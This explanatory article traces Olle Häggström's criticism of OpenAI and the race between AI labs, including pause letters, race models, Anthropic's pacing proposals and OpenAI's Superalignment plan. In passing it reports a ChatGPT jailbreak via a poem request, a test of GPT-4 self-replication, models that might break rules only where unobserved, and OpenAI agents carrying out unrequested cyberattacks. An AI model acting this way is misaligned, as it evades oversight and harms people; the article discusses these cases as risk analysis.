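# Olle Häggström's criticism of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the race between AI labs

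## Who is Olle Häggström, and how did he come to oppose OpenAI's course?

Olle Häggström is a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Since 2022 he has argued that OpenAI and its competitors are racing to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that they do not know how to make safe. In *With great power comes great responsibility*, Häggström (2025) called their conduct "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity". As late as 2021, however, he told readers to give up the idea of halting AI development.

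Häggström began his career proving theorems in probability theory. Midway through it, he says, this no longer motivated him enough, and he decided to work on whatever mattered most to humanity. An early result was *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a survey of technologies that might transform society, including AI. He did not yet know which of them would prove most important, and he thought the decisive AI breakthrough was probably decades away. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he concedes that the book's chapter on AI is now "very much out of date". In 2021 he published a book about AI, *Tänkande maskiner* (*Thinking Machines*). For the 2023 edition, published by Fri Tanke, he wrote a new chapter of some seventy pages, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), reviewing his old judgements and revising several of them.

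He is a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and an affiliated researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies. Häggström (2023) presented his concerns at a research seminar there in *Large Language Models, AI Risk and AI Alignment*. Most of his commentary appears on two blogs. He has written *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström maintains") since 2011, in a mix of Swedish and English, and it covers many subjects besides AI. Some posts there only introduce a video lecture. In one of these, *OpenAI and the Manhattan project*, Häggström (2023) expected criticism for the comparison in the title but called it apt. In November 2025 he added *Crunch Time for Humanity*, an English-language Substack newsletter, to reach new readers on AI. He also writes for Swedish newspapers and magazines, including *Kvartal*. Since 2025 he has been more active on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk,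 which he had read without contributing since 2009.

### OpenAI and the terms of the dispute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk was one of its funders and, according to the Fri Tanke chapter, wanted a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. OpenAI added a commercial arm in 2019. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT language models, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Its chief executive is Sam Altman. In the board crisis of November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman on the 17th, and he returned five days later.

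An AI system's *capabilities* are what it can do, and *AI alignment* is the work of making its goals and motivations fit what humans want. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* means one far more capable than any human across most of them. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on each competitor to move faster and take more risk because the others might.

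In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) told an audience in Lund that whoever builds a superintelligence creates a new species and makes humans only the second most capable, and that nobody should take for granted that this ends well for humans. Since the outcome depends on the AI's goals, he thinks the labs must solve alignment before they build a superintelligence. He has also grown wary of using AGI as a yardstick, because he thinks an AI could be better than humans at taking power while still failing at much that humans find easy, such as tying a shoelace.

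### The advice of 2021

In the final chapter of *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström addressed readers so frightened by his risk scenarios that they wanted to halt AI development altogether, and recommended that they drop the idea. His reasons were practical, and he still described it as "highly unclear" whether the benefits of further development outweighed the risks. The incentives to develop AI were so strong that he could not see it stopping unless civilisation collapsed, and anyone who campaigned for a halt would be up against the entire world. He thought it made more sense to accept that development would continue and look for ways to influence its direction. Earlier in the book, he had called the wish for an emergency brake understandable but completely unrealistic.

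This argument is respectable, because campaigners have limited time and credibility, and whatever they devote to a hopeless cause is unavailable for steering. But it depends on having a workable way to steer and enough time to do it. In 2021 Häggström believed there were both. He wrote that AGI might be a few decades away or might take a century or more, although he thought it unwise to dismiss the staff of OpenAI, whose median guess in a 2020 poll was 15 years. The approach to alignment he favoured was a programme by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI has no fixed goal of its own and must learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour.

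### From a lecture to two open letters

In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) wrote that he had been giving overview lectures on AI futures and alignment for years, with varying success. The one he put on YouTube on 16 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, differed in that he openly discussed the emergency brake. He also gave an example of how poorly OpenAI's safeguards worked. A user had asked ChatGPT for a poem about hot-wiring a car, and it refused, saying it could not assist with crime. The user replied that its job was only to deliver the poem, and ChatGPT then wrote it. A week after the lecture, the Californian researcher Katja Grace published a long essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Häggström recalls in the Fri Tanke chapter that the essay ended his nervousness about looking like a backward-striving neo-Luddite.

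Häggström's timelines, his estimates of how long AI will take to reach the decisive level, had been shrinking since about 2019. Early in 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who later left and led the work on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of AI development. Häggström writes that this contact finally made him take seriously "timelines measured in years, not decades".

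That same winter, Häggström took part in a debate in *Göteborgs-Posten*, Gothenburg's main daily newspaper, about OpenAI's role in the race towards AGI. On 24 February, during the debate, OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman's account of the company's intentions. Häggström had no room to discuss it in his final rejoinder, so he did so on his blog on 1 March. He began the post by quoting a passage from "an otherwise fairly reasonable (for its time) book" and calling it misguided, then revealed that it was his own advice from 2021, in *Tänkande maskiner*.

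Häggström still thought that slowing AI by law or other means was "a precarious undertaking", not least because of race dynamics between countries, but he retracted his conclusion that one should therefore not try. He now thought the risks had become so alarming, and the technical solutions so uncertain, that regulation was worth attempting to buy time.

Häggström met resistance in Gothenburg. Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, co-wrote an op-ed in *Göteborgs-Posten* accusing him of scaremongering. She repeated the objections in *AI*, an article in the university's magazine, GU Journal, arguing that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence, that a bigger neural network would not necessarily become superintelligent, and that researchers should concentrate on immediate problems such as fraud and political manipulation.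 In the same article, Häggström allowed that there might be hidden limitations and that AGI could be 20 or 30 years away, but he thought it would most likely come within a decade, or even the next year. Both accepted that scaling might not work, but they disagreed about how likely it was to work and how much precaution an uncertain but possibly fatal outcome calls for.

Three colleagues also attacked his view of AI by arguing that language models are only matrix multiplication with coefficients chosen by statistical methods. Häggström (2023) answered in *Are large language models intelligent?* that his own brain consists of atoms, none of which is intelligent, so a system built from unintelligent parts can be intelligent. He rebutted six other common arguments the same way, showing that each would also rule out human intelligence. This is an effective reply to people who say that machine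 intelligence is impossible in principle, but it does not show how intelligent the models of 2023 were or how soon their successors would be dangerous.

By then he had signed the first of two open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, just over a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and its signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as well as Russell and Musk. Häggström later wrote that most of them, himself included, considered the proposal neither realistic nor sufficient, and that its real purpose was to draw attention to the risks. He already wanted more than the letter asked for, and told GU Journal that he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research, who wanted an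 international agreement to ban the kind of research covered by the letter indefinitely. At the beginning of the same month he had written only that regulation to gain time was no longer out of the question.

The former member of parliament Mathias Sundin attacked the letter in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, arguing mainly that a pause would let China overtake the West. Häggström replied that Sundin had simply assumed that Chinese companies were less responsible than American ones, and that such talk fuelled the race.

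The second letter, which the Center for AI Safety in California released on 30 May, consisted of a single sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström has said that it could summarise the most important thing he wanted to say in his book. The first five signatories were Bengio, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Häggström also signed, and he took Altman's signature as a good sign, but warned that a chief executive who understands the risk can still be swayed by commercial pressure.

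In November 2023, the week of President Biden's executive order on AI and the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain, Häggström credited the two letters with a not insignificant part in making these political steps possible. The letters may well have contributed, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made AI front-page news that year, and it is hard to separate the letters' effect from that of the products.

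### The reasons he gives

The Fri Tanke chapter contains the clearest statement of why he changed his mind. Slowing AI down meant working against the market and against competition between companies and countries, while letting it run meant solving alignment in time for a technology that was advancing very fast. Both tasks looked enormous, but he argued that humanity's survival required success in at least one of them. It therefore seemed more and more irrational, he wrote, to single out the slowdown as too difficult to consider. He still thinks the incentives he described in 2021 are strong, but he had come to think worse of the alternative to slowing down.

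Häggström based his timelines partly on published forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the industrial revolution's. Two years later Cotra moved the date to 2040. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson had modelled how AI that helps with AI research could speed up that research. Häggström had also talked to people in Californian AI circles, and got the feeling that the closer they were to the centre of events, the sooner they expected the breakthrough. He admitted that this is not a satisfactory way to make predictions. In September 2023 he concluded that the decisive point might well come before 2030, but that the 2030s, the 2040s or later remained entirely reasonable guesses.

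The shorter timelines also changed what Häggström feared. He wrote on LessWrong that his concern once had a lot to do with a utopian long-term future. Now he worries mainly about whether he, his family and the other eight billion people alive today will survive into the 2030s and 2040s.

His doubts about alignment were more technical. He had lost some of his faith in Russell's programme, which he now suspected was the old fixed-goal approach in another form. Companies were instead using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people like. Häggström saw two weaknesses in this method. RLHF can get a model to behave well 99 times out of 100, which is tolerable in a chatbot but not in a system that could take over the world. It also depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. If a future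 model writes a program of 100,000 lines, no human rater can check it for a trojan horse, so developers can't distinguish training the model never to break the rules from training it to break them only where nobody notices.

These are good reasons to think that RLHF alone will not be enough. They do not show that every other method will fail, and Häggström did not say that they did. He borrowed a scale from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, on which alignment could be trivial, as hard as developing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as solving the mathematical problem P versus NP, or impossible. Häggström argued for somewhere around the middle or further towards impossible, but granted that nobody knew and that some unknown phenomenon might even make the problem solve itself. He worried that the leading developers might rush ahead, believing the problem was easier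 than it is.

### An outsider's view

Häggström comments on the frontier labs from outside. Apart from his conversations with people in the field, he uses public sources such as company reports, blog posts, podcast interviews and US congressional hearings. He also relies on writers who follow the industry more closely than he can, and has called the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter an invaluable source. To give his reaction to "Planning for AGI and beyond", he pasted in the one by Scott Alexander, his favourite AI blogger, because his own had been nearly identical.

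An outsider can check whether a company's plan is coherent, compare what its chief executive says in different settings, and ask whether anyone has the right to impose such risks on other people. For example, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI reported in the model's documentation that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing so and that the risks needed further research. Häggström put the word "probably" in italics and concluded that the company was gambling with everyone's future. The documentation is public, so readers can judge for themselves whether he was too harsh.

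In the Fri Tanke chapter he went further and wrote that he could not quite shake off the suspicion that an OpenAI employee had planted the remark about further research as a discreet piece of whistleblowing. This was a guess that he could not confirm from the published text. He also has to guess at the motives of the company's leaders, the results of tests it keeps to itself, and the models it has not released. He has acknowledged the difficulty on technical matters too. OpenAI had suggested that AI assistants might help humans supervise more advanced AI, and he wrote that this idea involved so many ifs and buts that an outside assessor could hardly put any faith in it. His comment fairly reports what the company had managed to convey to him, but it is weaker evidence about whether the idea would work.

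Häggström's reliance on Mowshowitz and Alexander also calls for some caution. Both come out of the circle around LessWrong, which he has followed since 2009, so when the three agree, their views are not three independent assessments. He raised a similar worry himself about Cotra and Davidson, who were close colleagues. He wrote that there might be something in it, but that one should be careful about dismissing the leading thinkers in a field merely because they move in the same small circles.

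## Why does he think competition makes the labs reckless?

In a blog post of February 2024, Häggström wrote that the labs could not properly align even the language models of the day, yet released them anyway in a "crazy race" whose first prize might be hugely profitable dominance of the market. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5. Google had tried to make the model draw people with a suitable demographic mix, and the bizarre results caused a scandal. He granted that this did little harm beyond embarrassing Google. But he expected alignment to become harder as models got better at planning, persuasion and deception, and the same haste could then do real damage. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute.

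Capabilities are also advancing faster than alignment research, and AI itself could widen the gap. Häggström (2026) writes in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a lab could deploy hundreds of thousands or even millions of them, and they would build even better AI researchers. Superintelligence might then follow within months.

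He thinks this point has come much closer since November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator, published a report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) quoted Buck Shlegeris, the head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who interprets the report as finding that AI has raised Anthropic's rate of progress by about 70%. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, who rounded this up to nearly a doubling and calculated what would happen if the trend continued. The first doubling had taken about a year of progress, so at twice the speed the next would take six months, then three months, then six weeks and so on, adding up to a year. Cotra called the calculation naive and expects software improvements to hit a ceiling eventually, though one far above today's level. The report covers only one company, which redacted much of it, so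 the evidence that AI is speeding up research is much stronger than the evidence for any particular timetable.

In Häggström's view, nobody has a convincing plan for aligning the AI that the labs are racing to build. After listening to an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is the hope that more capable AI will solve the problem for them. A company without competitors could wait, but a lab that waits during a race may lose to a rival with no better plan. So the labs keep going, and he accuses them of recklessness for doing so.

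### An example with two labs

A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not Häggström's, shows how a race can lead two labs to go fast even when both would rather be careful. The labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to go fast or be careful. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of the prize. A lab that goes fast alone has an 80% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 8% if one goes fast and 10% if both do. Each lab's payoff is its chance of the prize times 100, minus the risk of catastrophe times the loss it assigns to a catastrophe.

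| A lab's situation | Chance of the prize | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff if the loss is 200 | Payoff if the loss is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 50% | 2% | 46 | 38 |
| Fast, rival careful | 80% | 8% | 64 | 32 |
| Careful, rival fast | 20% | 8% | 4 | −28 |
| Fast, rival fast | 50% | 10% | 30 | −10 |

At a loss of 200, a lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 64 rather than 46 if the rival goes slow, and 30 rather than 4 if the rival goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and get 30 each, when they could have had 46 each by going slow.

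At a loss of 600, being careful is best if the rival is careful (38 against 32), but going fast is still best if the rival goes fast (−10 against −28). A lab that held back alone would give up most of its chance of the prize and lower the risk only from 10% to 8%. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if the lab thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be careful too. Above a loss of 1,500, being careful is better even if the rival goes fast.

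### Pessimism about agreement, and Aschenbrenner's advice

In June 2024 Häggström distinguished pessimism about humanity's ability to solve the technical problem of alignment from pessimism about its ability to decide collectively not to build an AI that might wipe it out, a distinction he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Pessimism about either is a reason to work harder on the other. But he thought undue pessimism about reaching a collective decision was much more lethal, because it can be self-fulfilling. A competitor who believes the others will not hold back has less reason to hold back. Alignment is different, he argued, because researchers would keep working on such an interesting problem even if most people thought it hopeless, though he allowed that despair could do some damage there too.

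This matches the example with a loss of 600, where two labs with the same interests can end up careful or fast depending on what each expects the other to do. It doesn't match when the loss is 200, because a lab then goes fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful, and only a rule that changes the payoffs will help. Häggström's claim therefore holds only if competitors fear a catastrophe enough to stop if the others do.

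He used the distinction against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had just published the report *Situational Awareness*. Häggström admired the report as an inside view of the labs, and it was his standard recommendation on AI scenarios for ten months, until *AI 2027* replaced it. But he objected to its advice that the United States race towards AGI as fast as possible. In Häggström's reading, Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment and extremely pessimistic about agreement, and declared it impossible that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back unless an obviously superior United States forced it to. Häggström called this combination "super dangerous" and said Aschenbrenner had not sufficiently explained his reasons for it.

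The criticism is fair. If alignment is hard, a country that wins the race still ends up with an AI it cannot control, and a rival that expects the United States to race has good reason to race too. But while Häggström's post shows that Aschenbrenner assumed too much, it contains no evidence about what Beijing would accept, so it leaves open whether an agreement is possible. Amodei makes a milder version of the argument about China. He says that not building the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with those powers and to take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

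In his interview, Christiano argued that the labs' security is so poor that foreign adversaries could steal their models and methods. That makes it harder for the labs to stop, because a rival might carry on with the stolen work. It also weakens the case for racing, because a lead is worth less if somebody can steal it.

There are courses between racing and stopping. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026) summarised a strategy paper in which the research organisation RAND advised the United States to keep its options open and, among other things, to develop technology to verify possible agreements. RAND still aims for American advantage, but following this advice would preserve the option that Aschenbrenner dismissed.

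Häggström meets the same fatalism in Sweden. Adam Cwejman, the political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*, listed the political and market forces behind the race in a podcast and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström agreed that the obstacles were real but thought it premature to call them insurmountable when nobody had tried to overcome them.

### Three ways to survive

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström (2026) sorted the futures without an AI catastrophe into three groups. Technical obstacles may halt progress before AI can overpower humanity. Alignment may prove much easier than expected, or even happen by default. Or humanity may stop the race with a moratorium, indefinitely or until safety is properly guaranteed. He presented this as a first approximation, because the three can combine. For instance, a technical obstacle that delayed superintelligence until 2070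 might give researchers the decades they need to solve alignment.

He finds all three plausible. Steep growth curves eventually flatten out, although he sees no strong reason to expect that soon. He gives easy alignment somewhat better odds than Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly because the question is so difficult that everyone may be confused about it. But he won't bet the future of humanity on either. He argued that people who oppose a moratorium are making that bet, and that most of them should say how likely they think a technical wall or easy alignment is, and why.

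Some people do openly predict that AI progress will stall before superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough, and that talk of self-improving AI lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical questions. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, a researcher at the same Stockholm institute as Häggström, called predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build one. Häggström replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that the same reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention, since anyone who could describe it fully would already have made it.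 His reply defeats the general argument but does not show that superintelligence is likely by 2030. METR's report is more directly relevant to that question because it measures AI that is already speeding up AI research.

Others count on alignment being easy because they expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to be moral. Häggström answers that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, and that an AI can know human values thoroughly without adopting them. He points to how humans, the most intelligent species so far, treat pigs and chickens.

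Häggström's account of his opponents is incomplete. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) grants that there is a moderate existential risk but still opposes a pause. Wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off the investment that drives progress and bring on a long AI winter, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking the risk. This argument doesn't assume that AI progress will stall or that alignment is easy. Häggström compares worrying about AI to insuring a house against fire, which makes sense even if you don't believe the house will burn. But whether to buy insurance also depends on its price, and Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, would see a long moratorium as a large sacrifice. Häggström could reply that the labs have no right to take the gamble on everyone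 else's behalf, but that is a separate argument.

Häggström makes one exception, in a footnote, for those who consider a moratorium literally impossible. He has "no patience" for them, although in 2021 he himself called an emergency brake completely unrealistic.

### What a common rule would change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the race mathematically. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a takeoff, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Each lab therefore keeps the gains from its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds.

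In Gan's model, racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, get through the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore provides no evidence that the danger is real, only an estimate of how much of an assumed danger a binding rule could remove. That share is still large if the assumed risk is 25%, which the rule reduces to about 4%. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk falls from 75% only to 47%.

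Gan's results partly support Häggström's emphasis on market dominance. If Gan first removes the advantage that speed gives in the contest for the prize, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each lab count all of the danger it adds, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. When the assumed risk is lowered to 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the labs' disregard for the danger to others matters slightly more than the prize.

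In the model, delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes every later level of capability less dangerous. Without that learning, a slower takeoff only exposes people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Häggström suspects that alignment may be extremely hard. If a few more years of research would not solve it, slowing the race would help little, and the case for a moratorium has to depend on stopping the race.

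The model gives less support to his hope that trust could hold the labs back. A voluntary pledge to go at the common pace would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up again, as in the two-lab example with a loss of 200. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no speed limit and no penalties. In the model, if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would offset part of the extra safety by racing harder.

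In other models, the answer depends on how high the risk is. In one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which Gan discusses, two firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. Gan's own model covers labs within one country, so it doesn't resolve the objection about China.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has long replied to critics of the race that a lab can change the race's direction from within. Amodei says the company aims to show that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that the labs compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In the two-lab example, this would mean that customers reward caution. With a loss of 200, a lab with a careful rival would do better by being careful too if a lone fast lab's chance of the prize fell from 80% to below 62%. If that chance fell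 below 54%, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought this was enough, and called for the labs to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek global coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

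Amodei also defended not slowing down earlier. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Now there was plenty to study, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. Häggström signed the letter but never thought such a pause sufficient, and the objection has less force against the indefinite ban he already favoured.

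Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market. Häggström compared the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, when the driver needed to stop.

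Amodei's second essay, a few months later, proposed principles for AI legislation, including outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also gave figures for Anthropic's own slowdown. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if AI needed six more generations to get beyond human control, this would gain humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He withdrew his earlier figure of 50 km/h as too generous and replaced it with 85 km/h.

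Amodei would like a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. But according to Häggström, he will not impose it on Anthropic without guarantees that OpenAI and the others will do the same. Similarly, in the two-lab example with a loss of 600, a lab would be careful if it could count on its rival to be careful too. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab would merely "change who the front-runner is" (quoted via the newsletter *The Deep View* in Stephen Downes's 2026 commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

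Häggström rejects the condition and writes that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever the others do. This puts him with Mowshowitz and against Scott Alexander in a debate about whether the labs should stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow down somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, so one lab stopping alone is a poor substitute for a rule. But if rivals respond as they do in the model, it would lower the risk as well as change which lab is in front.

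### The model Anthropic withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general users. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the model had found thousands of security vulnerabilities in several major operating systems and web browsers within weeks, and that Anthropic considered it far better than earlier models at exploiting them. Häggström (2026) published a post about the decision on 10 April and asked in its subtitle whether this meant "we are out of the woods".

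The case counts against the crudest version of his argument, that a lab in a race releases whatever it has. Anthropic had a model that customers would have paid for, and for a time it did not sell it to the general public. Anthropic largely did what Häggström had advised in February 2024, when he wrote that if you have built something you worry might cause a catastrophe, a wise move is not to deploy it.

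He had added that it would be better still not to build it, and Anthropic did not meet that standard. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) between making AI development safer, judging how risky it is, and restraining capabilities when safety requires it. Anthropic judged a risk and limited access, but it had already developed the capability. Anthropic also cited the danger that people would misuse the model, whereas Häggström mainly fears an AI with goals of its own. A lab can still use a model it keeps from customers to develop the next one, and that part of the race worries him most.

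The restraint did not last long. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and described it as similar in capability to the model it had withheld. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was sceptical of the alarm over the model, complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and rushed it out. A kinder reading is that Anthropic used the two months to make the release safer, as a careful lab should. Within days of the release, the US government ordered restrictions on the new model.

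## What does he find wrong with OpenAI's safety plans, and what did the departures add?

Between February 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI published four documents about how it planned to handle the dangers of its technology. Häggström criticised all four, with objections ranging from the company's timing to its statistics.

### A promise to be careful later

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued for releasing stronger and stronger models one at a time, so that people and institutions could adapt while the stakes were still low. He said OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. He thought it important that independent auditors examine new systems before release, and he thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used.

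Häggström (2023) reacted with a comparison borrowed from Scott Alexander, in which ExxonMobil issues a fine statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". A reader might wonder whether any single moment marks the start of the threat, why the company should not be careful now, and whether it would keep pumping oil while waiting for a final proof that never came.

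Alexander qualified the comparison in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023). He found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from ExxonMobil, because every extra bit of warming does harm, whereas an AI may be harmless until it reaches some level of capability. There are also real arguments for going fast first, such as that a careful lab with a two-year lead might do best to save that lead for when dangerous models exist and researchers can study them. Alexander doubted that this would work, because OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind despite its early lead, and rivals had then matched OpenAI's models within months. His main complaint was that even harmless chatbots speed up the field and leave alignment researchers less time. Still, he concluded that critics should welcome the commitments and hold OpenAI to them. Häggström told his readers that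 Alexander's post weighed which parts of the gut reaction were right, and urged them to read it, so he did not present the comparison as a finished argument.

OpenAI released GPT-4 eighteen days after publishing the document, which is hard to reconcile with giving society time to adapt. OpenAI's position on audits has also softened. Under its 2025 safety rules, outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities "when available and feasible", if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it.

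### Superalignment and the people who left

In July 2023, OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. Like Häggström, it did not think RLHF would be enough, because human raters could not keep up with one. OpenAI therefore set up a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the problem.

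The team would first build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning its more capable successors. To make the first AI trustworthy, the researchers planned to use AI systems to help people judge work too hard to judge unaided, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date". That was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company's computing power grew.

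In February 2024 Häggström summarised OpenAI's plan as building an advanced AI and having it solve the safety problem, since no human knows how to make advanced AI safe. He granted that the plan might work, but called it "a huge leap into the dark" and no basis for staking the survival of the species.

Häggström's summary leaves out the plan's best feature, which is that the first AI researcher would be only about as capable as the people checking it. Leike discussed the plan and its difficulties in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Elsewhere he argued that people need not work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to align the next generation of models, a substantially easier problem, and that generation can help with the one after. The plan's weakness is that every handover has to succeed. If there were ten handovers, each with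 an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is about 60%. Those numbers are invented, and a good team might catch and repair a failure, but nobody at OpenAI could say what the real numbers were. Häggström was right that the plan was a gamble, though OpenAI itself had said that success was not guaranteed.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company dissolved their team, which had lasted ten months, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in the board crisis, made no public complaint about safety and said he was confident that OpenAI would build a safe AGI. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot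 more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Later that month the board formed a Safety and Security Committee.

Häggström discussed the departures on 22 May in an interview for John Sherman's podcast *For Humanity*. He called Sutskever and Leike OpenAI's two leading safety researchers, and later wrote that Leike had left "in disgust".

Until then, Häggström had argued mostly from what OpenAI published. Leike's account added testimony from a man who had run the safety programme and said that the company neglected it. Leike's complaint about computing power also concerned a specific promise. But his statement was about priorities and resources, and it does not show that the plan would have failed if OpenAI had given it enough of both. Sutskever's departure is much weaker evidence, given what he said at the time.

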